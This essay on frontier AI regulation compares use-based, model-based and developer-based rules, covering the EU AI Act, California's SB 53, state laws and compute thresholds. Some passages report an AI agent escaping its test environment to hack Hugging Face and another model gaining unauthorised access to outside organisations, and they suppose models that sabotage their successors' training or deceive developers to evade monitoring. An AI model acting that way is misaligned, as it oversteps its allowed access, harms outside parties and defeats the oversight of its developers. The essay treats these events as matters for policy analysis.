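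Wang, Selbst, Barocas and Venkatasubramanian (2026) raise a different objection, which would hold even if developers could see everything their users did. They argue that general-purpose models share no single regulatory objective, so rules at the level of the model end up broad but shallow. A regulator who approves a medicine knows which disease it should treat and can judge whether it does so safely enough, but the same language model may sort CVs, summarise a patient's notes and write a birthday poem. Inventing a detail is a serious fault in the medical summary but may improve the poem. A rule for the whole model can require its developer to document it, test it and report accidents, but it can hardly set a limit on how often the model invents things.

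This argument is convincing for accuracy and discrimination, where the acceptable error depends on the task, but less so for a capability that is dangerous in much the same way wherever it appears. A regulator worried about a model that can break into hospital networks does have a fairly clear objective, which is to keep strangers from using it to do so. Use-based duties are weak here because a criminal gang will not register its use or comply with an audit. The stronger downstream defences that Narayanan and Kapoor propose would help, but hospitals replace old equipment slowly, and attackers could break in before they do.

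### The EU AI Act as a test

The European Union's AI Act began as a use-based law. The European Commission's April 2021 proposal banned a few practices, such as social scoring by governments, and put heavy duties on high-risk uses. The Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting, credit scoring and robot-assisted surgery among high-risk uses. Suppliers of these systems must, among other things, manage risks, use suitable training data and provide for human oversight. Chatbots and deepfakes carry lighter disclosure duties, and most other systems carry none. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Risk without borders* describes the Act as regulating concrete uses rather than the technology itself. That fits the proposal, but the final law also has a chapter on general-purpose models.

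The need for it arose because the proposal assigned most systems to tiers by their "intended purpose", meaning the use that the supplier specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. This works for a program sold to rank job applicants, but a large language model has no such purpose. Its developer could stay out of the high-risk tier by naming no high-risk use, even though customers would use the model for hiring and lending. If regulators instead counted every possible use, almost every such model would be high-risk, including one that people used only for poems. And a small company that built a hiring tool on someone else's model would become the supplier of a high-risk system, with duties concerning training data it had never seen.

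Governments had noticed this before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The position EU ministers adopted a week later already contained provisions on general-purpose systems, though it left most of the detail to the Commission. ChatGPT's popularity made the question urgent, and in June 2023 the European Parliament voted for binding duties on developers of what it called foundation models.

France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for model developers during the final negotiations. In a joint paper of November 2023, they argued that the risks lie in the applications of AI rather than in the technology, and proposed codes of conduct for the developers, without penalties at first. They also feared for European competitiveness. France had a promising young developer in Mistral, and Germany had Aleph Alpha. Parliament's negotiators insisted on binding rules, and the two sides compromised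 in December 2023.

Under the compromise, developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give information to the companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of some open-source models are exempt from the first two duties. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate the models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, but the usefulness of this threshold is disputed.

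Wang and colleagues' description fits the duties that apply to all general-purpose models well, since they consist mostly of paperwork, but it fits the systemic-risk duties less well. The code of practice that accompanies the Act focuses on a few dangers, including cyberattacks and loss of control over a model. This narrower objective let its drafters ask developers for much more work on each danger.

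The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law of July 2026, then changed the timetable. Most of the dates in the table come from the European Parliamentary Research Service's briefing *AI Act*, updated in October 2026.

| Part of the Act | Trigger | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bans | A listed practice, such as social scoring | Eight have applied since February 2025, and the ban on sexual images without consent and child abuse material since 2 December 2026 |
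| Transparency | Contact with a chatbot, or synthetic content | In force since August 2026, with extra time until 2 December for marking by some older systems |
| General-purpose models | Placing a model on the EU market | Duties since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
| Listed high-risk uses | Intended purpose, such as sorting CVs | Postponed from August 2026 to December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | A safety role in a product such as a machine | Postponed from August 2027 to August 2028 |

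The use-based rules at the core of the 2021 proposal therefore do not yet apply, while regulators can already enforce the chapter on general-purpose models that legislators added later. One reason is that detailed duties need detailed standards. The Research Service reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and that by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk AI, on quality management. National authorities were late as well. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026) cites a parliamentary briefing that says only eight member states had notified the Commission of their contact points by March 2026, seven months after the deadline. By contrast, a single body, the Commission's AI Office, supervises the relatively few developers of general-purpose models.

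Model-based rules were easier to start partly because most of them are less demanding, so their easier start does not show that they work better. They also lack harmonised standards, and the Commission has not yet requested any. Developers can follow the code of practice, but this does not give them the legal presumption of compliance that a standard would. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are excessive. She calls the Omnibus changes "more cosmetic than real" because they postpone these requirements but leave them in place.

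The AI Office now has substantial powers over AI models. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can demand documents, obtain access to models, order corrections and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, with additional questions for developers of models with systemic risk. Staffing may limit what it can do with the answers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a study by the policy group Pour Demain, which found the planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise models by 2030.

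The first hard case concerns two accidents in the summer of 2026. An OpenAI agent broke out of its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that the Commission is investigating both companies. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) says that by November the Commission had asked them for further details on how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and what they had changed in response.

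It is uncertain whether the Act covers the break-in at Hugging Face. The European Commission considers the Act's definitions of AI systems and models wide enough to include agents. But the Act exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, and lawyers mentioned in Constantin's article say this puts testing outside the Act. The Commission might answer that the exemption does not extend to tests in real-world conditions, though an accidental break-in does not fit that description well. If the lawyers are right, the Act could cover a break-in that happened a week after a model's release but not the same break-in a week before it, even though the damage would be identical.

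## Laws that cover frontier models and their developers

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025. The law already existed when OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face, but it did not cover the break-in, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines two categories of developer, the first by training compute and the second by both compute and company size. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, counting the original run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. It becomes a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates also had revenue above 500 million dollars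 in the previous year.

Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new frontier model that states, among other things, the model's intended uses. It must also report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Large developers must also write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, protect unreleased model weights from theft and manage the risks of using their own models internally. They must regularly send the state summaries of the risks from internal use. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but only from large developers, so a smaller developer that hides an incident breaks the law without risking this fine.

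According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, SB 53 only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. The law doesn't set a level of safety that models must meet, but a large developer can be fined for writing a strict framework and then ignoring it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) defends this approach as a response to Collingridge's dilemma, though without using his name, because the law first makes companies produce the evidence that later rules will need.

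The harms it names are extreme. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over 1 billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
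- evade the control of its developer or user

SB 53 does nothing for a father tricked by a cloned voice into sending money, or for an applicant rejected by a biased program. Its definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. Developers must report the theft of a model's weights or the loss of control of a model only if it results in death or injury. A model's deception of its developer to escape monitoring can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to elicit it. If an agent breaks into another company's computers and injures nobody, the incident usually won't meet the definition.

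OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but after the break-in it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In November, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) set out recommendations for state safety standards, independent testing during and after training, and a power to order emergency shutdowns. These would replace much of the trust that the "trust but verify" approach places in developers with rules written by the state.

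### New York, Illinois and Congress

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and signed the amended version in March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the amended law as close to California's SB 53. The original applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million in compute to train, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that the final version covers the same models as SB 53. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and large developers help pay for oversight.

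Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Illinois was the first state to require independent safety audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The New York and Illinois laws do not take effect until January 2027, so only California's is now in force. The table draws on Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) and the same firm's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

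| | California | New York, as amended | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Main authority | Attorney general and Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Attorney general |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
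| Outside audits | Not required | Not required | Yearly from 2028 |
| Special whistleblower rules | Yes | No | Yes |

All three laws put their duties on developers. SB 1047, the earlier California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would also have put duties on companies that rent out computing power, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

Congress could override state laws but had not done so by early December 2026. A bipartisan House draft would displace them for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A later Senate draft would also override them, impose a duty of care on AI companies, and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

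### Why act before anyone uses the model

Rules about uses apply only once somebody uses a system for a regulated purpose, which is too late to prevent some harms. A thief who copies a model's weights can train away its safeguards, and nobody can recall the copy. A public model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen would be available to everyone at once, including people unknown to regulators.

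Internal use is the least familiar case. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Anthropic had three unreleased models between August and November 2026 and was already using the newest internally. That model scored 186.3 on the company's own capability index, compared with 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2, its strongest public model. If such a model sabotaged the training of its successor or escaped from a test, a statute that regulates employers, banks and hospitals would bind nobody involved, because the model has no customers.

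The argument also assumes that developers can prevent these harms in ways that others can't. Few companies train frontier models, and each controls its own security, tests and release dates. A hospital can install fixes faster, but it can't decide how well an AI company guards its model's weights. Congress reasoned similarly in 1893 when it made railway companies, rather than their workers, responsible for train brakes.

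Critics answer that a model's danger depends on the setting in which it is used, as Narayanan and Kapoor's phishing example suggests. If so, a developer can't measure that danger in a laboratory, and a law that requires it to try will produce guesswork.

Many risks depend on the setting in which a model is used, but the law can still reasonably place duties on developers. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by what may follow from the developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, so the definition already includes the setting. It also excludes information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form, so it takes into account what is available outside the model. Developers also create much of the setting when they decide who gets access and whether to monitor how those people use the model. They know far less about how a bank or a school will use it, so a duty on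 the bank or the school makes more sense in those cases.

### How compute thresholds work

A legislature that wants to act this early needs a trigger it can apply before a model has done anything. Training compute is the usual choice. It is the number of arithmetic operations, mostly additions and multiplications, that computers perform to train a model. Engineers estimate it with a simple formula:

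training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the pieces of text, often parts of words, from which the model learns. The model uses each parameter for roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many again, for a total of six. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs about

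6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations.

That is a little under two thirds of the EU's threshold of 10^25 and about a sixteenth of California's 10^26. A model with four times the parameters, trained on four times the tokens, would need sixteen times the compute, just over California's threshold. The formula covers only the main training run, while SB 53 also counts later training.

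Compute has practical advantages as a trigger. A developer can estimate it before training starts, so it knows in advance which duties it will have. Outsiders can check the estimate against the chips a company had and how long it ran them. A high threshold also spares university groups and most start-ups, because they can't afford enough chips to reach it. SB 53 lists similar considerations for the officials who will review its definitions each year: whether developers can tell in advance if they are covered, how simple that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it.

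Compute is only a proxy for capability, as Wang and colleagues also argue about technical triggers, and the relation between the two keeps changing. Better algorithms and data let developers reach the same capability with less compute. A developer can also train a small model on a large model's answers, and SB 53 does not specify whether the large model's compute counts towards the small model's total. Models can also improve by reasoning for longer when answering a question, which does not add to their training compute.

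### Anthropic's figures

In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. This showed publicly that the compute proxy had failed. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, was responding to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for AI companies to pace their own progress. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan also thinks a developer could stay at the frontier in future without any single run above 10^26. In early 2025, Anthropic had said that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26 model but that later models would be much bigger, according to a note published by Willison (2025).

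In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov points out that the word "most" in the disclosure allows for the largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more. If they did, Anthropic is still a large frontier developer under SB 53, because one such model is enough.

But most of SB 53's duties apply only to a developer's frontier models. Suppose a company trains one model with 3 × 10^26 operations and then a better one with 6 × 10^25. The company doesn't have to publish a release report for the second model or cover it in its published framework, and the law only encourages the company to report an accident involving that model. If the company had never trained the first model, SB 53 would not apply to the company at all, even if it had revenue of 50 billion dollars. New York's amended law covers the same models and so has the same gap.

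SB 53's whistleblower chapter reaches further, protecting certain safety staff at a frontier developer who disclose a specific and substantial danger from any of the developer's foundation models, regardless of training compute. These employees could therefore warn the attorney general about the better model, even though the company would have no duty to report on it. In the EU, a model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations would be well above the threshold for systemic risk, and the European Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

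California could lower its threshold. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic has been asking since June 2026 for a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. The revenue test would still keep the heaviest duties off small companies, so the change would affect them little. But if the compute needed for a given capability fell by two-thirds each year, a tenfold cut would offset only about two years of that decline. California's Department of Technology must recommend updated definitions by January 2027 and every year after, but the legislature would have to pass them.

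Replacing compute with another measure of the model is difficult. Pachocki favours pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training, before reinforcement learning. Kaplan objects that this measure misses what reinforcement learning adds. According to 机器之心, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower (better) loss than o3, 0.876 against 0.902, but scored 137 on Anthropic's capability index, while o3 scored 149. A limit based on loss would therefore have stopped the weaker model first. Kaplan adds that developers could make their loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, since no customer pays for it. Capability tests come closer to measuring what lawmakers care about, but a company can't know the results before training, when some of the duties should already apply.

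Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers use it for experiments and synthetic data as well as for training runs. A company's total compute use may therefore indicate its position better than the size of any single run, which is a reason to look at the company.

### Covering the developer instead of the model

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, which the Carnegie Endowment published in 2025, Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has since joined OpenAI, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, proposed regulating frontier developers as companies instead of basing rules on how AI is used or on a model's properties. They argue that rules based on use create paperwork for many businesses that only want to adopt AI, and don't address dangers that arise during development. Rules based on a model's properties rely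 on proxies such as training compute, which reasoning models had already made less reliable by 2025. They also argue that much depends on a company's general conduct, such as its security, its internal use of AI and its treatment of employees who raise concerns, which neither kind of rule adequately addresses.

They suggest basing coverage on how much a company spends on AI research and development in a year. Suppose the threshold were 1 billion dollars. A company that spent 8 billion would be covered whether its best model took 10^27 operations to train or 10^25, so it could not escape the law by training more efficiently. A university laboratory that spent 5 million would not be covered, even if it built something clever. Similarly, bank supervisors examine how a bank manages risk as a whole instead of approving each loan.

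Ball and Ramakrishnan propose duties similar to SB 53's. A covered company would disclose and follow its safety and security policies and protect its models and research secrets from theft. Outsiders could check that it does so. Ball and Ramakrishnan are more committed to the trigger than to a particular list of duties, which could start with transparency and become stricter as evidence accumulates.

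SB 53 already has a revenue test for developers, but applies it only to those that have crossed the compute threshold. That order matters, as Anthropic's figures show. The choice of revenue over spending also matters, because a start-up that has raised 5 billion dollars and sells nothing would escape the framework duty even if it trained the most capable model in the world. A spending test would cover that start-up, but spending is easier to manipulate than it looks, since a conglomerate could book chips as general cloud infrastructure and researchers as product staff. The law would need accounting rules and would have to count affiliates together, as SB 53 does for revenue.

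A small company might build a dangerous model cheaply and stay below a spending threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan's case depends on frontier development staying expensive. So far it has, because even efficient training runs require expensive experiments. But the efficiency gains that undermine the compute threshold will eventually help small companies too, probably some time after the leaders. A legislature could keep a second trigger for models that show specific dangerous capabilities in tests, whoever made them. This would bring back some of the difficulty of measuring models, but only for the few companies below the spending threshold that come close to the frontier.

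Open models are harder to cover. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can modify them, and most of the people who do will be far below any spending threshold. A large developer's duties can still govern the decision to publish, the last point at which one company controls the model. But they have no effect on weights that are already public or on a foreign developer that ignores the law. A model-based trigger has much the same weakness, because a regulator still can't recall weights that people have downloaded.

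Companies that deploy models also make decisions the developer can't control. If a lender uses a general-purpose model to reject applicants from certain neighbourhoods, the developer may never find out. Entity-based law is not meant to deal with this, and a legislature can leave it to lending and discrimination law. The political risk is that a government that has regulated five famous companies may feel it has finished regulating AI. The newest Californian bill would target only the five fastest-moving AI companies and cap the share of computing power they devote to AI that improves itself, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). A company in sixth place would be exempt, however capable its models were.
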